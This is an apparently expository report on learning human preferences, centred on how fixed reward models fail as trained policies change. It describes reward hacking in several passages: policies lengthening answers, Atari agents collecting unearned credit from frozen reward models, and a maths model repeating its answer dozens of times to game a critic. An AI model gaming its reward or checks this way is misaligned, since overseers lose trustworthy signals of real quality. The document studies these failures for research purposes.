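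Their experiments support that more modest claim. Adding response times raised a small language model's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for simulated people whose tastes differed from those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for people like those in training. They also used real choices that 42 people made between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices from each unfamiliar person, the model predicted further choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gain in data on choices between a smaller payment today and 10 dollars later. Estimates pooled across people came closer to individuals' own preferences when they used response times, and kept improving after the choice-only estimates had levelled off.

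Response times are hard to measure reliably, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A slow answer may mean that the person stepped away. In this model of decisions, a person who barely notices a large difference also takes a long time, so times alone may not resolve the ambiguity that Xing describes. Still, they are easy to keep. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments designed for other purposes have time stamps from which researchers can recover response times. Some old records may therefore contain unused information about people who can no longer be asked, provided that nobody removed the time stamps.

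### Answers made on the spot

Paul Slovic and other psychologists argue that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, so the form of the question partly determines the preference. This report has so far assumed that the preference exists before anyone asks, and that the difficulty is finding out what it is.

In a well-known 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 people to choose between two bets with similar average payoffs, over a series of pairs. One bet in each pair offered a very likely small win and the other a less likely large one. Later the same people put a price on each bet separately. Every time they had chosen the likelier win, 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to people paying more attention to the chances when choosing and to the amounts when naming a price.

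Other details of a question can also affect people's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, though the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) also warns that how a question is phrased can influence the preferences people state.

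A system that had stored only the choices between bets would infer that most of these people put a higher value on the bet they were more likely to win, while one that had stored only the prices would infer the opposite. Storing both would expose the conflict, but the system would still need another normative assumption about which kind of answer to trust. Asking the people might not give a stable answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one answer to a puzzle about risk.

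If a woman has no preference until she is asked, her absence prevents her from forming one. There is no existing answer to lose information about, so a prediction of what she "really" preferred would be neither right nor wrong. A system that acts anyway is making a decision for her that she never made. Developers could give the prediction a definite target by specifying a procedure, such as predicting what she would have chosen after seeing the question in both forms. They would then need to keep the exact wording and order of the questions with her answers, since she was responding to those wordings.

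The opposing view is that people have stable values and that awkward questions distort their answers. Economists have traditionally equated preferences with choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that treating choices as rational is often a good enough approximation. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets were also unfamiliar and close in value, unlike the choice of a morning drink. Work on response times gives this view some support. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that people use the speed of someone's decisions to predict that person's choices in unseen comparisons. It would be surprising if such predictions worked when people made up every answer on the spot.

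Someone who thinks people construct their answers when asked could reply that they do so in regular ways, which would make the answers predictable without any stored value behind them. How often people repeat an answer is relevant evidence but cannot settle the dispute, because habit also produces repetition. Most likely, both views are partly right. Answers about familiar choices whose consequences people have lived with probably reflect something that existed before the question, while a first answer about an unfamiliar trade-off may not. If so, a value model has the least support when it predicts new kinds of decision, because a person who can no longer be asked has left no view on them to find.

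### A room that someone has already arranged

People also leave evidence about questions nobody asked them. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could learn what people want from the state of a place where they have lived, because they will already have arranged it partly to suit themselves. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain the idea in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* with a robot that enters a room containing an intact vase. If the owner had wanted the vase broken, it would be broken by now, so she probably wants it intact.

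Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with equal probabilities that the owner wants the vase broken, does not care about it, or wants it intact. After she has spent several years in the room, the chance that the vase is still intact is 5% if she wanted it broken, 95% if she wanted it intact, and perhaps 50% if she did not care, since she might well have knocked it over while crossing the room. Seeing the vase intact, the robot revises its probabilities to 3% for wanting it broken, 33% for not caring and 63% for wanting it intact. If she had moved in an hour ago, the vase would almost certainly be intact in every case, and the robot would learn almost nothing. The strength of the evidence depends on how long she was there and what she was able to change.

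Shah and colleagues' method evaluates every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state, and favours the values that make that state most likely. This is feasible only in very simple simulated grid worlds. Lindner and colleagues extended it to more complex simulations by training networks to work backwards from the observed state and infer what the person had just done and what the world was like before. Their algorithm also simulates forwards from those pasts, using its current estimate of the person's values, and adjusts the estimate until the two simulations agree. The algorithm could infer how a simulated cheetah had come to be balancing on its front leg, and imitate the skill. A single snapshot was enough for some skills, though it included the speed of each joint, which a photograph would not show.

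The state of a room reflects what people had the time and power to do as well as what they wanted. In Lindner and colleagues' example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess does not show how clean he would like it to be. The method also assumes that people act roughly in line with their values. A man who always did the opposite of what he wanted could leave his room in the same state as a neighbour who did what he wanted, just as the two tea drinkers left the same record.

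One snapshot is also too little to show which features of a room matter. Lindner and colleagues warn that a learner left to find those features by itself might reward only the exact state it observed, and so keep every cup where the owner last put it down. They therefore first used separate data to teach their system how to describe the environment.

After someone dies, the arrangement of their home may be the only evidence of their preferences on matters nobody asked them about. But it is easier to destroy than a file of stored answers. Once a robot starts tidying, the room increasingly reflects the robot's decisions, so the robot would need to save a description of the room before moving anything.

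## How a fixed reward model fails as the system trained on it changes

A chatbot's reward model is trained on people's comparisons of replies from an early version of the chatbot. Training the chatbot against the reward model leaves those comparisons unchanged but changes the replies that the reward model has to score. After enough training, the chatbot writes replies unlike any that people compared. The reward model still scores them, although nobody has tested it on anything similar.

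Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers in the record are always better, a reward model fitted to them gives longer answers higher scores, which is correct within the record. Training then makes the answers longer. At some length the extra words stop helping, but the score keeps rising, so training keeps adding words. Gao and his co-authors had seen this happen in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

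The reward model stays the same and still ranks the chatbot's old answers as well as it did on the first day. Its accuracy falls only because further training changes the chatbot's answers. The damage therefore depends on the amount of training, not on how much time passes. If developers stopped training the chatbot when people could no longer be asked, and users kept sending the same kinds of prompt, this problem would not appear even ten years later.

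Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show the process in a simple task. An action is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface above it. The starting policy picks points around the centre. They compared pairs of those points and fitted a reward model, a network with four hidden units, to the results. The model ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its rankings of new pairs quickly became less accurate as training moved the policy elsewhere. The true reward rose for a while and then fell.

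More comparisons from the centre would not have solved this, because a network with four units cannot reproduce the whole surface, and a good fit at the centre can be a bad fit near the edge. Ackermann et al. show that when a reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the old policy's outputs. A larger network might be able to match the whole surface, but it would still need comparisons from the right places.

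### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL = Σ P_new(y) × ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. It is zero if the new policy gives every reply the same probability as the old one did, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that used to be rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a chatbot used to write short replies 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and training reverses the proportions. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76 nats.

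The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. The chatbot writes n replies to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for the best of two replies, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. It grows slowly because every candidate comes from the original policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and each step starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

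KL divergence measures every change in the output distribution, including changes unrelated to quality. If a chatbot starts ending each reply with a different pleasantry, its KL divergence from the original model may be large even though its replies are no better or worse. A well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal with only a small KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

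### The score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation had often occurred in practice before 2022, but measuring it takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

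At first both scores rose. Later the small model's score went on rising while the gold score fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward from best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(α − βd)

and the gain from reinforcement learning followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

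With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give these gains:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Replies to choose from | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | about 196 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Choosing from 147 replies already gives 96% of the largest possible gain, so a developer who stopped early would lose little. Losing the entire gain would take 196 billion replies to one prompt, which nobody would generate. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because it can keep changing the policy for as long as someone pays for the computing. However, its curve bends more slowly, and the same α and β would put its peak at d ≈ 55, although the fitted values differ between the two methods. When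 Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the small model's score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from luck. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise, and both vary equally. Then replies that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better than average in gold score, on average, because picking high scores also picks lucky ones. This makes the real gain smaller than the gain in score, but it cannot make quality fall, since a higher score still means a better reply on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies moving outside the range on which the reward model learned, as in the example of answer length, but this is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

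Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once left it unchanged. This matters when people have stopped answering, because no new comparisons can be collected. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping early. It did not produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting one, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

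The gold model in these experiments was a language model with a scoring layer, like the reward models learning from it, and unlike people, it never contradicted itself. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

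### A ceiling set by the number of answers

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The quality of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of all replies relevant. People have answered M comparisons between replies, chosen in advance, and the policy may move at most K nats from where it started. The average gain in quality over the starting policy is then at most

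σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula contains two limits, and the smaller one applies. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In this model the quality of one reply gives no information about the quality of another, so the expected quality of a reply that nobody compared is average. A policy can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2pM replies, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The limit on movement is similar, because reliably picking the best of N replies takes up to ln N nats, so a policy limited to K nats can choose from about e^K replies.

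If p = 0.01 and there is no limit on how far the policy can move, the gain is at most about 3.9σ with 100,000 comparisons and about 4.45σ with 1,000,000, so ten times as many answers raise the ceiling by 14%. The same tenfold increase would help more with a smaller record. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise the ceiling from 2.47σ to 3.26σ. The formula also suggests how far to let a policy move. With 100,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats, and moving further risks overoptimisation without raising the ceiling.

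The formula does not depend on when people answered. If they stop after 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling stays at 3.9σ. Another 900,000 answers would have raised it by 0.55σ, but the system never had that information. This is compatible with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because the ceiling limits the best policy that anyone could build from the record. A particular policy can rise towards it and then fall if developers keep training against a flawed reward model.

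Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of people, label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. They fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to samples from 600 pairs to the full set, then used each model to choose among up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. A curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. When they added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the curve still accounted for roughly 95% to 96%.

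A curve based on plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. Curves based on √M or M itself fitted far worse. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with the number of answers, but weaker evidence that they grow with the square root of ln M. The 3.9σ figure is a poor guide to any actual chatbot, because real reward models generalise from one reply to similar ones and nobody knows the right value of p.

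Aouad and colleagues measured each gain at its peak, which they used the gold model to find. Their experiments therefore show how much gain the comparisons could support if someone who knew the true quality decided when to stop. A developer who has lost contact with people would not have that knowledge and would have to stop by a rule such as K ≈ ln(pM), where p is a guess. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with policies changed by training, to future work.

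### Getting more out of old comparisons

If a reward model has become a bad fit because the policy moved, one remedy is to fit it again, paying most attention to the old comparisons that resemble what the policy does now. The technique is called importance weighting. When the developer refits the model, each comparison of replies a and b counts in proportion to

weight = (P_new(a) × P_new(b)) / (P_old(a) × P_old(b))

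Return to the chatbot whose replies went from 90% short to 90% long, and suppose the developer has 1,000 comparisons from the old version.

| Pair | Comparisons in the record | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short replies | 810 | 1/81 | 10 |
| One short, one long | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Two long replies | 10 | 81 | 810 |

After weighting, the record has the mix of pairs that the new chatbot would produce, without any new labels. But ten comparisons now carry 81% of the weight, and a careless answer in one of them counts 81 times. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 65,790, or about 15. An estimate from the weighted record is roughly as uncertain as one from 15 new comparisons of the new chatbot's replies.

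The record is intact, but reweighting it can correct only some of the reward model's error on long replies, because the record contains too few answers about them. If it had contained no pairs of long replies, no reweighting could have made up for their absence.

The problem is much worse for real replies, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments. If a policy becomes 10% more likely to produce each of the 100 fragments in a reply, the whole reply becomes about 14,000 times more likely. With weights that large, a handful of comparisons would determine the result. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's error approaches the minimum as the record grows, but their bound on that error is proportional to the largest weight.

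They dealt with this by flattening the weights. The developer trains the policy, refits the reward model to the same comparisons with new weights, and trains the policy again. Each time, the penalty on movement keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the original. After three such rounds, a 1-billion-parameter model summarising online posts beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training. Both figures are averages of three runs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. A 6.9-billion-parameter model improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on chatbot prompts were only about 3 points. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

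The weighting's contribution is harder to determine. In one comparison, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model and changed only the penalty, so that the policy had to stay near its latest version. That alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any reweighting. They also flattened the weights heavily. They used a form of the ratio that cannot exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison could count for more than about 1.002 times its normal weight, though a pair that had become very unlikely could fall further below it. They do not report a run that refitted the reward model with equal weights, so the last 4 points could be due as much to refitting as to weighting.

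The small drawn task gives clearer evidence that the weighting itself helps. With the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible reward within three rounds, while standard training stalled. In the language experiments, a fourth and a fifth round raised the win rate to 74.4% and then 74.9%. The gains were levelling off, as one would expect if the old comparisons contained little more useful information, though there could be other causes.

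Computing a weight requires the probability that the original policy gave to each stored reply. A developer who wants to use the method later therefore has to save either the policy that wrote the replies or these probabilities, along with the comparisons. Public collections of human preferences often mix replies from many models, and Ackermann and colleagues leave open the case of data from other policies.

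### What fresh answers would add

The obvious alternative is to show people pairs of the new policy's replies. Ackermann and colleagues set it aside only because it is costly and slow. Gao and colleagues estimate its value under simplifying assumptions. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d by reinforcement learning in k equal stages, and before each stage people supply fresh comparisons for a new reward model. The final gain is then

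R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, a policy that travels a distance of 10 on one reward model gains 5.4. Splitting that distance into two equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh answers from people, raises the gain to 6.8, and four stages raise it to 8.2. Each doubling of the number of stages adds about 1.4. The gain improves because each reward model scores only replies close to the ones people compared. In this calculation, fresh answers don't reduce the effect of luck in selecting high scores, which would be the same at every stage.

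The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to break down when the stages are very short. Still, it shows what a developer loses when people leave partway through training, because the remaining stages have to use the last reward model even as the policy moves further from the replies that model was fitted to.

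This does not contradict the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, in which ten times as many answers add so little, because their formula covers pairs chosen before anyone knew which replies would turn out well. It does not cover choosing new pairs from the policy's current replies. A thousand answers about current replies may help far more than a thousand extra answers about old ones. In the example of short and long replies, 1,000 fresh comparisons would include about 810 pairs of long replies, compared with 10 in the old record.

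Developers have preferred to collect fresh feedback during training for some years. Gao and colleagues recommend doing so periodically, and cite 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that did. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, in several rounds that used new outputs from the model. In 2017, Christiano's backflipping robot, described earlier, already depended on feedback collected during training.

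For mathematics, developers now often avoid the problem by using an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a stored correct one. The checker applies the same rule to any solution, however unusual, so it still works when the policy's style changes. Someone has to supply a correct answer for every training problem, but nobody has to judge the policy's new outputs. No such checker exists for whether a reply is tactful, or whether a traveller would rather take the train.

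### A frozen critic that kept its accuracy

The best evidence that a fixed reward model can keep working comes from a study of mathematical reasoning. During reinforcement learning, developers sometimes train a second network, called a critic, to predict whether a partly written solution will turn out right, and they normally discard it afterwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, kept a critic they had trained on 563,200 solutions marked by an automatic checker. They froze it and used it as the only source of reward while training a 4-billion-parameter language model for roughly 300 further steps, with 1,024 new solutions at each step.

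The critic scored a correct solution above an incorrect one about 96% of the time on solutions from a late stage of its own training. Over 310 more steps of training the language model with the critic frozen, that accuracy showed no significant trend, with estimated changes between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points per 100 steps. At step 300, the language model solved 41.1% of problems on average across four tests, compared with 41.8% for a model trained with the checker throughout. Both had started from 40.0%.

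So a reward model need not get noticeably worse as soon as training changes the policy. But the test was fairly mild. The language model gained only 1.1 percentage points with the frozen critic and 1.8 with the checker, which suggests that its solutions did not change much. Li and colleagues also took the language model from step 700 of the earlier training and the critic from step 800, so the critic had already learned from later versions of the language model than the one they restarted.

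The measure also pools all the problems, so a critic can do well on it by recognising which ones are hard. When Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the frozen critic ranked them correctly about 84% of the time. A policy needs a reward that distinguishes between such attempts, but the test for a decline over the 310 steps appears to have used only the pooled figure.

The pass mark applied to the critic's score did become too lenient during training. Li and colleagues had corrected the score for the critic's tendency to favour short solutions, then set the pass mark so that about as many solutions would pass as were really correct. The share that passed was 0.5 to 1 percentage point too high at the start and 4.5 to 5.4 points too high by step 300. The critic still put solutions in much the same order, but more wrong ones passed. When Li and colleagues used the checker for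 a random half of the solutions, the excess ended at only 1.3 points.

The pass mark was also essential. In an earlier run that rewarded the raw score, solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points. With a length correction but no pass mark, accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, higher than the checker-trained model ever reached, and then fell to 16.2%. By the end, the model stated its answer an average of 68 times per solution, up from about 2, and almost all its solutions reached the length limit.

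During that decline, the critic's pooled ranking accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 93.2%. A developer who looked only at this number would probably have thought the critic was fine, even though the policy had become worse than when it started. A pass mark limits the damage because a solution that already passes gets no extra reward for a higher score, so the policy has less to gain from trying unfamiliar kinds of solutions. The same idea might help with a reward model of human preferences, but Li and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and with one family of language models.

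Mathematics is also an easier case than human preferences, because a correct solution is correct for everyone and the training problems kept coming from the same collection. Li and colleagues also still had the checker, so they could tell that the ranking had held while the pass mark had slipped. Making the same measurement for a model of human preferences would require people to judge the new outputs.

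## Experiments in which the human stops giving feedback

A video game has a built-in score that researchers can use to check a reward model without asking anyone. They hide the score from the learning system, train the system on judgements of its play, and look at the score afterwards. This is why the most direct tests of what happens when feedback stops come from games and simulated robots. All but one of these tests date from before 2025 and used networks far smaller than a modern language model, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

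In the earlier experiments, a program usually answered in place of a person, choosing whichever clip had the higher hidden score. Fatigue and changes of mind didn't affect its answers, so any harm came from when the answers stopped rather than from their quality.

### All the answers at the start

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system that asked for comparisons only at the beginning of training. The normal version asked about some clips before the policy had learned anything, then kept asking throughout training, but less and less often. Both versions used about the same number of answers, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program gave all the answers.

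The early answers alone produced poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy reaches different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained agent misses most balls in Pong, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and very few won.

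The record still held all 5,500 correct answers, but probably few of them were about winning points, and the answers that would have taught the agent to win were never collected. The test is harsher than many real absences because the answers stopped before the policy had learned anything. Someone who leaves halfway through training has at least judged some competent play.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

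A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, collected feedback throughout training and only then stopped updating the reward model. In each of nine games, an agent first imitated an expert's recorded play and then trained against a reward model, which learned from 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. They collected the first 500 comparisons at the start and the rest during training, which lasted 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play. For each game, they then trained a new agent from scratch against the fixed reward model from the best run.

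The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though their reward models were complete from the first step. Ibarz and colleagues show the new agents' scores only in a bar chart, but they give numerical scores for agents that kept receiving answers during training.

| Game | Expert player | Agent trained while answers continued | Agent trained on the game's own score |
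|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In all three games, the frozen model's score for the new agent rose steeply while the real score collapsed. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern in language models. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to slightly mistimed rewards. The reward models' totals generally matched the game's well over about a minute of play, but less closely over a second or two.

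Suppose a character scores 100 points for picking up a key, and the reward model gives credit when the character is still one step away. In ordinary play this hardly matters, because a character that gets that close nearly always takes the key. But a new agent can step up to the key and back indefinitely, collecting credit each time without ever scoring.

Some of the original agents also found loopholes, and their real scores dropped for a while as the reward model's scores rose. But the labelling program then received clips of the new trick and marked them down, and the next update to the reward model corrected the error. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. Continuing feedback helped because it corrected errors the agent had just found, which would have been hard to list and ask about before the feedback ended.

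*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reprints one of these curves, notes that a reward model must be accurate even about situations its agent has never been in, so that it can steer the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. Better reward models could in principle remove the loopholes. The paper says that whether they can do so in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about the method.

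The evidence from the frozen models has limits. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games, and the three games where it occurred are unusually hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none. The program labeled those pairs as ties, so the reward model learned little from them. Ibarz and colleagues also froze only one reward model per game, and they started a new agent from scratch, which is a different test from letting the old agent continue after the answers stop.

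### Training a second agent

Starting again from scratch is still a realistic test, because after people have gone, a developer may want to replace the policy with one that uses a better network or training method, and the new policy would have to learn from the old reward model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines how well this works. The first agent, called the sampler, produces the behaviour shown in the clips for comparison. A second agent, the relearner, trains from scratch on the frozen reward model. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner does badly on the true reward even though the sampler did well.

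One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they fitted ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Samplers with more training ran better, but their reward models produced worse relearners.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good running. Nearly all the comparisons are then between good clips and slightly better ones, so the reward model learns little that would help a robot that can barely move. The clips from a less-trained sampler covered the whole range from bad to good. This is a hypothesis based on clips from example runs. It complements a 2017 finding by Christiano and colleagues that a reward model trained only on a beginner's clips could not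 guide a more skilled player. A record that will be used to train new agents later probably needs clips from every stage of learning.

McKinney and colleagues also used a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, in which an agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the record contained little about the outside room, and the reward model's scores for it were largely arbitrary. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward model averaged the scores of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so their results did not reveal the problem. McKinney and colleagues calculated the relearners' policies directly, so bad luck in training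 could not explain the failures.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose every inside square scores 1.5, and the scores of 50 outside squares are random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is a 97% chance that at least one outside square scores higher than the inside squares, and a relearner would go to that square and stay there. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to about 2%. Real networks fitted to overlapping answers share some of their errors, so averaging would help less.

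Averaging needed no new answers from people, so these failures were recoverable. But the averaged model had no more information about the outside room than a single network did, so it would probably also have missed anything people valued there.

The HalfCheetah result may not be general, because in the grid environment longer sampler training did not make relearning failures significantly worse. Both environments are simple, and a program supplied the comparisons, making random mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. McKinney and colleagues also point out that relearning failure may not matter to someone who only needs the first agent to keep doing the same task in the same environment. That person can keep the agent and discard the reward model.

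### Handing over to a model of the trainer

In an older line of research, a person watches the agent live and reacts to its behaviour. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, lets a trainer mark the behaviour as good, bad or neutral. The system learns to predict the trainer's reaction to each possible action and takes the action with the most favourable predicted reaction. Deep TAMER (2018) does this with neural networks, so it can handle more complex inputs such as images.

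COACH (2017) treats a reaction as a comparison with the agent's current behavior, so "good" means better than usual. If people react this way, a stored reaction can become outdated even though the trainer's standards stay the same, because an action that was better than usual in the first minute may be worse than usual in the tenth.

These methods generally required the trainer to stay. Christiano and colleagues note that the agent in the COACH experiments learned only during sessions when the trainer gave feedback. Most studies also had fewer than ten trainers, often including the method's designers.

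*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for continuing an agent's training after the human stops giving feedback. Fifty adults with no knowledge of the method judged an agent's performance in three games: bowling; Find Treasure, in which the agent searched a maze it could see only in part; and Hide-and-Seek, in which it chased an opponent through a maze. Each person rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer, and the system added the rating to the game's own reward. A second network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten.

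In the two mazes, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of an agent trained on the game's reward alone, and up to 50% higher than those of an improved Deep TAMER given the same amount of human time. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

These figures do not show how much the stand-in network contributed, because a person had guided the agent for ten minutes before the network took over. A clearer test would have had some agents continue with only the game's reward after those ten minutes, but the main results include no such agents. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the network itself only by looking at its predictions for play that was not in its training data.

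Zhang and colleagues also do not say outright whether the game's reward continued after the person left. It probably did, because they describe the network as replacing the person in a system that adds ratings to the game's reward. If so, the agents still had a correct but infrequent signal of success. People who die or fall into a coma usually leave no such signal.

### A better fit to the same ratings

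*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the ratings from those 50 people. Ji and Chen also had a copy of each agent saved when its trainer stopped, so they could fit a new reward model and continue training from that point without collecting more ratings. Each person had rated the agent for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in each maze. Training then continued without the person for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes.

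Ji and Chen noticed that people often gave very different ratings to nearly identical play at different times. They suggest that people's standards shifted, so that exploring earned praise early on but not once they expected results. A network that simply predicts the ratings can then learn the wrong order, as in this invented example:

| What the agent does | Early ratings | Later ratings | Average |
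|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the maze | 10 ratings of 0.6 | 90 ratings of −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Stands still | 90 ratings of 0.1 | 10 ratings of −0.7 | 0.02 |

The person rates exploring above standing still in both periods, but standing still has the higher average rating because most of its ratings come from the early period, when the person rated more generously.

Ji and Chen avoided this by comparing only ratings given close together. They took a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and compared all 45 pairs, treating the play with the higher rating as preferred. They then moved the window along by one rating and repeated this. If two ratings differed by less than 5% of the rating range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), they recorded a tie, since such a small difference might mean nothing. Finally, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

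At two ratings a second, a ten-minute session produces 1,200 ratings and about 10,800 different pairs. The pairs are derived only from the ratings, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about what the person wanted than the ratings do. They probably contain less, since they leave out the exact size of each difference and every comparison between ratings more than five seconds apart. The pairs worked better because they were easier to learn from. When Ji and Chen removed either the window or the margin, the agents performed noticeably worse.

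This version, called Pref-GUIDE Individual, fits a separate reward model to each person's ratings. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 people and for the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, before the experiment. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents trained by people with higher test scores tended to do better, although the correlation they print, 7.522, must be a mistake because no correlation can exceed 1. Pref-GUIDE Individual clearly outperformed GUIDE in all three games with the top 15, but did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure with all 50, which Ji and Chen attribute to bias and noise in some people's ratings.

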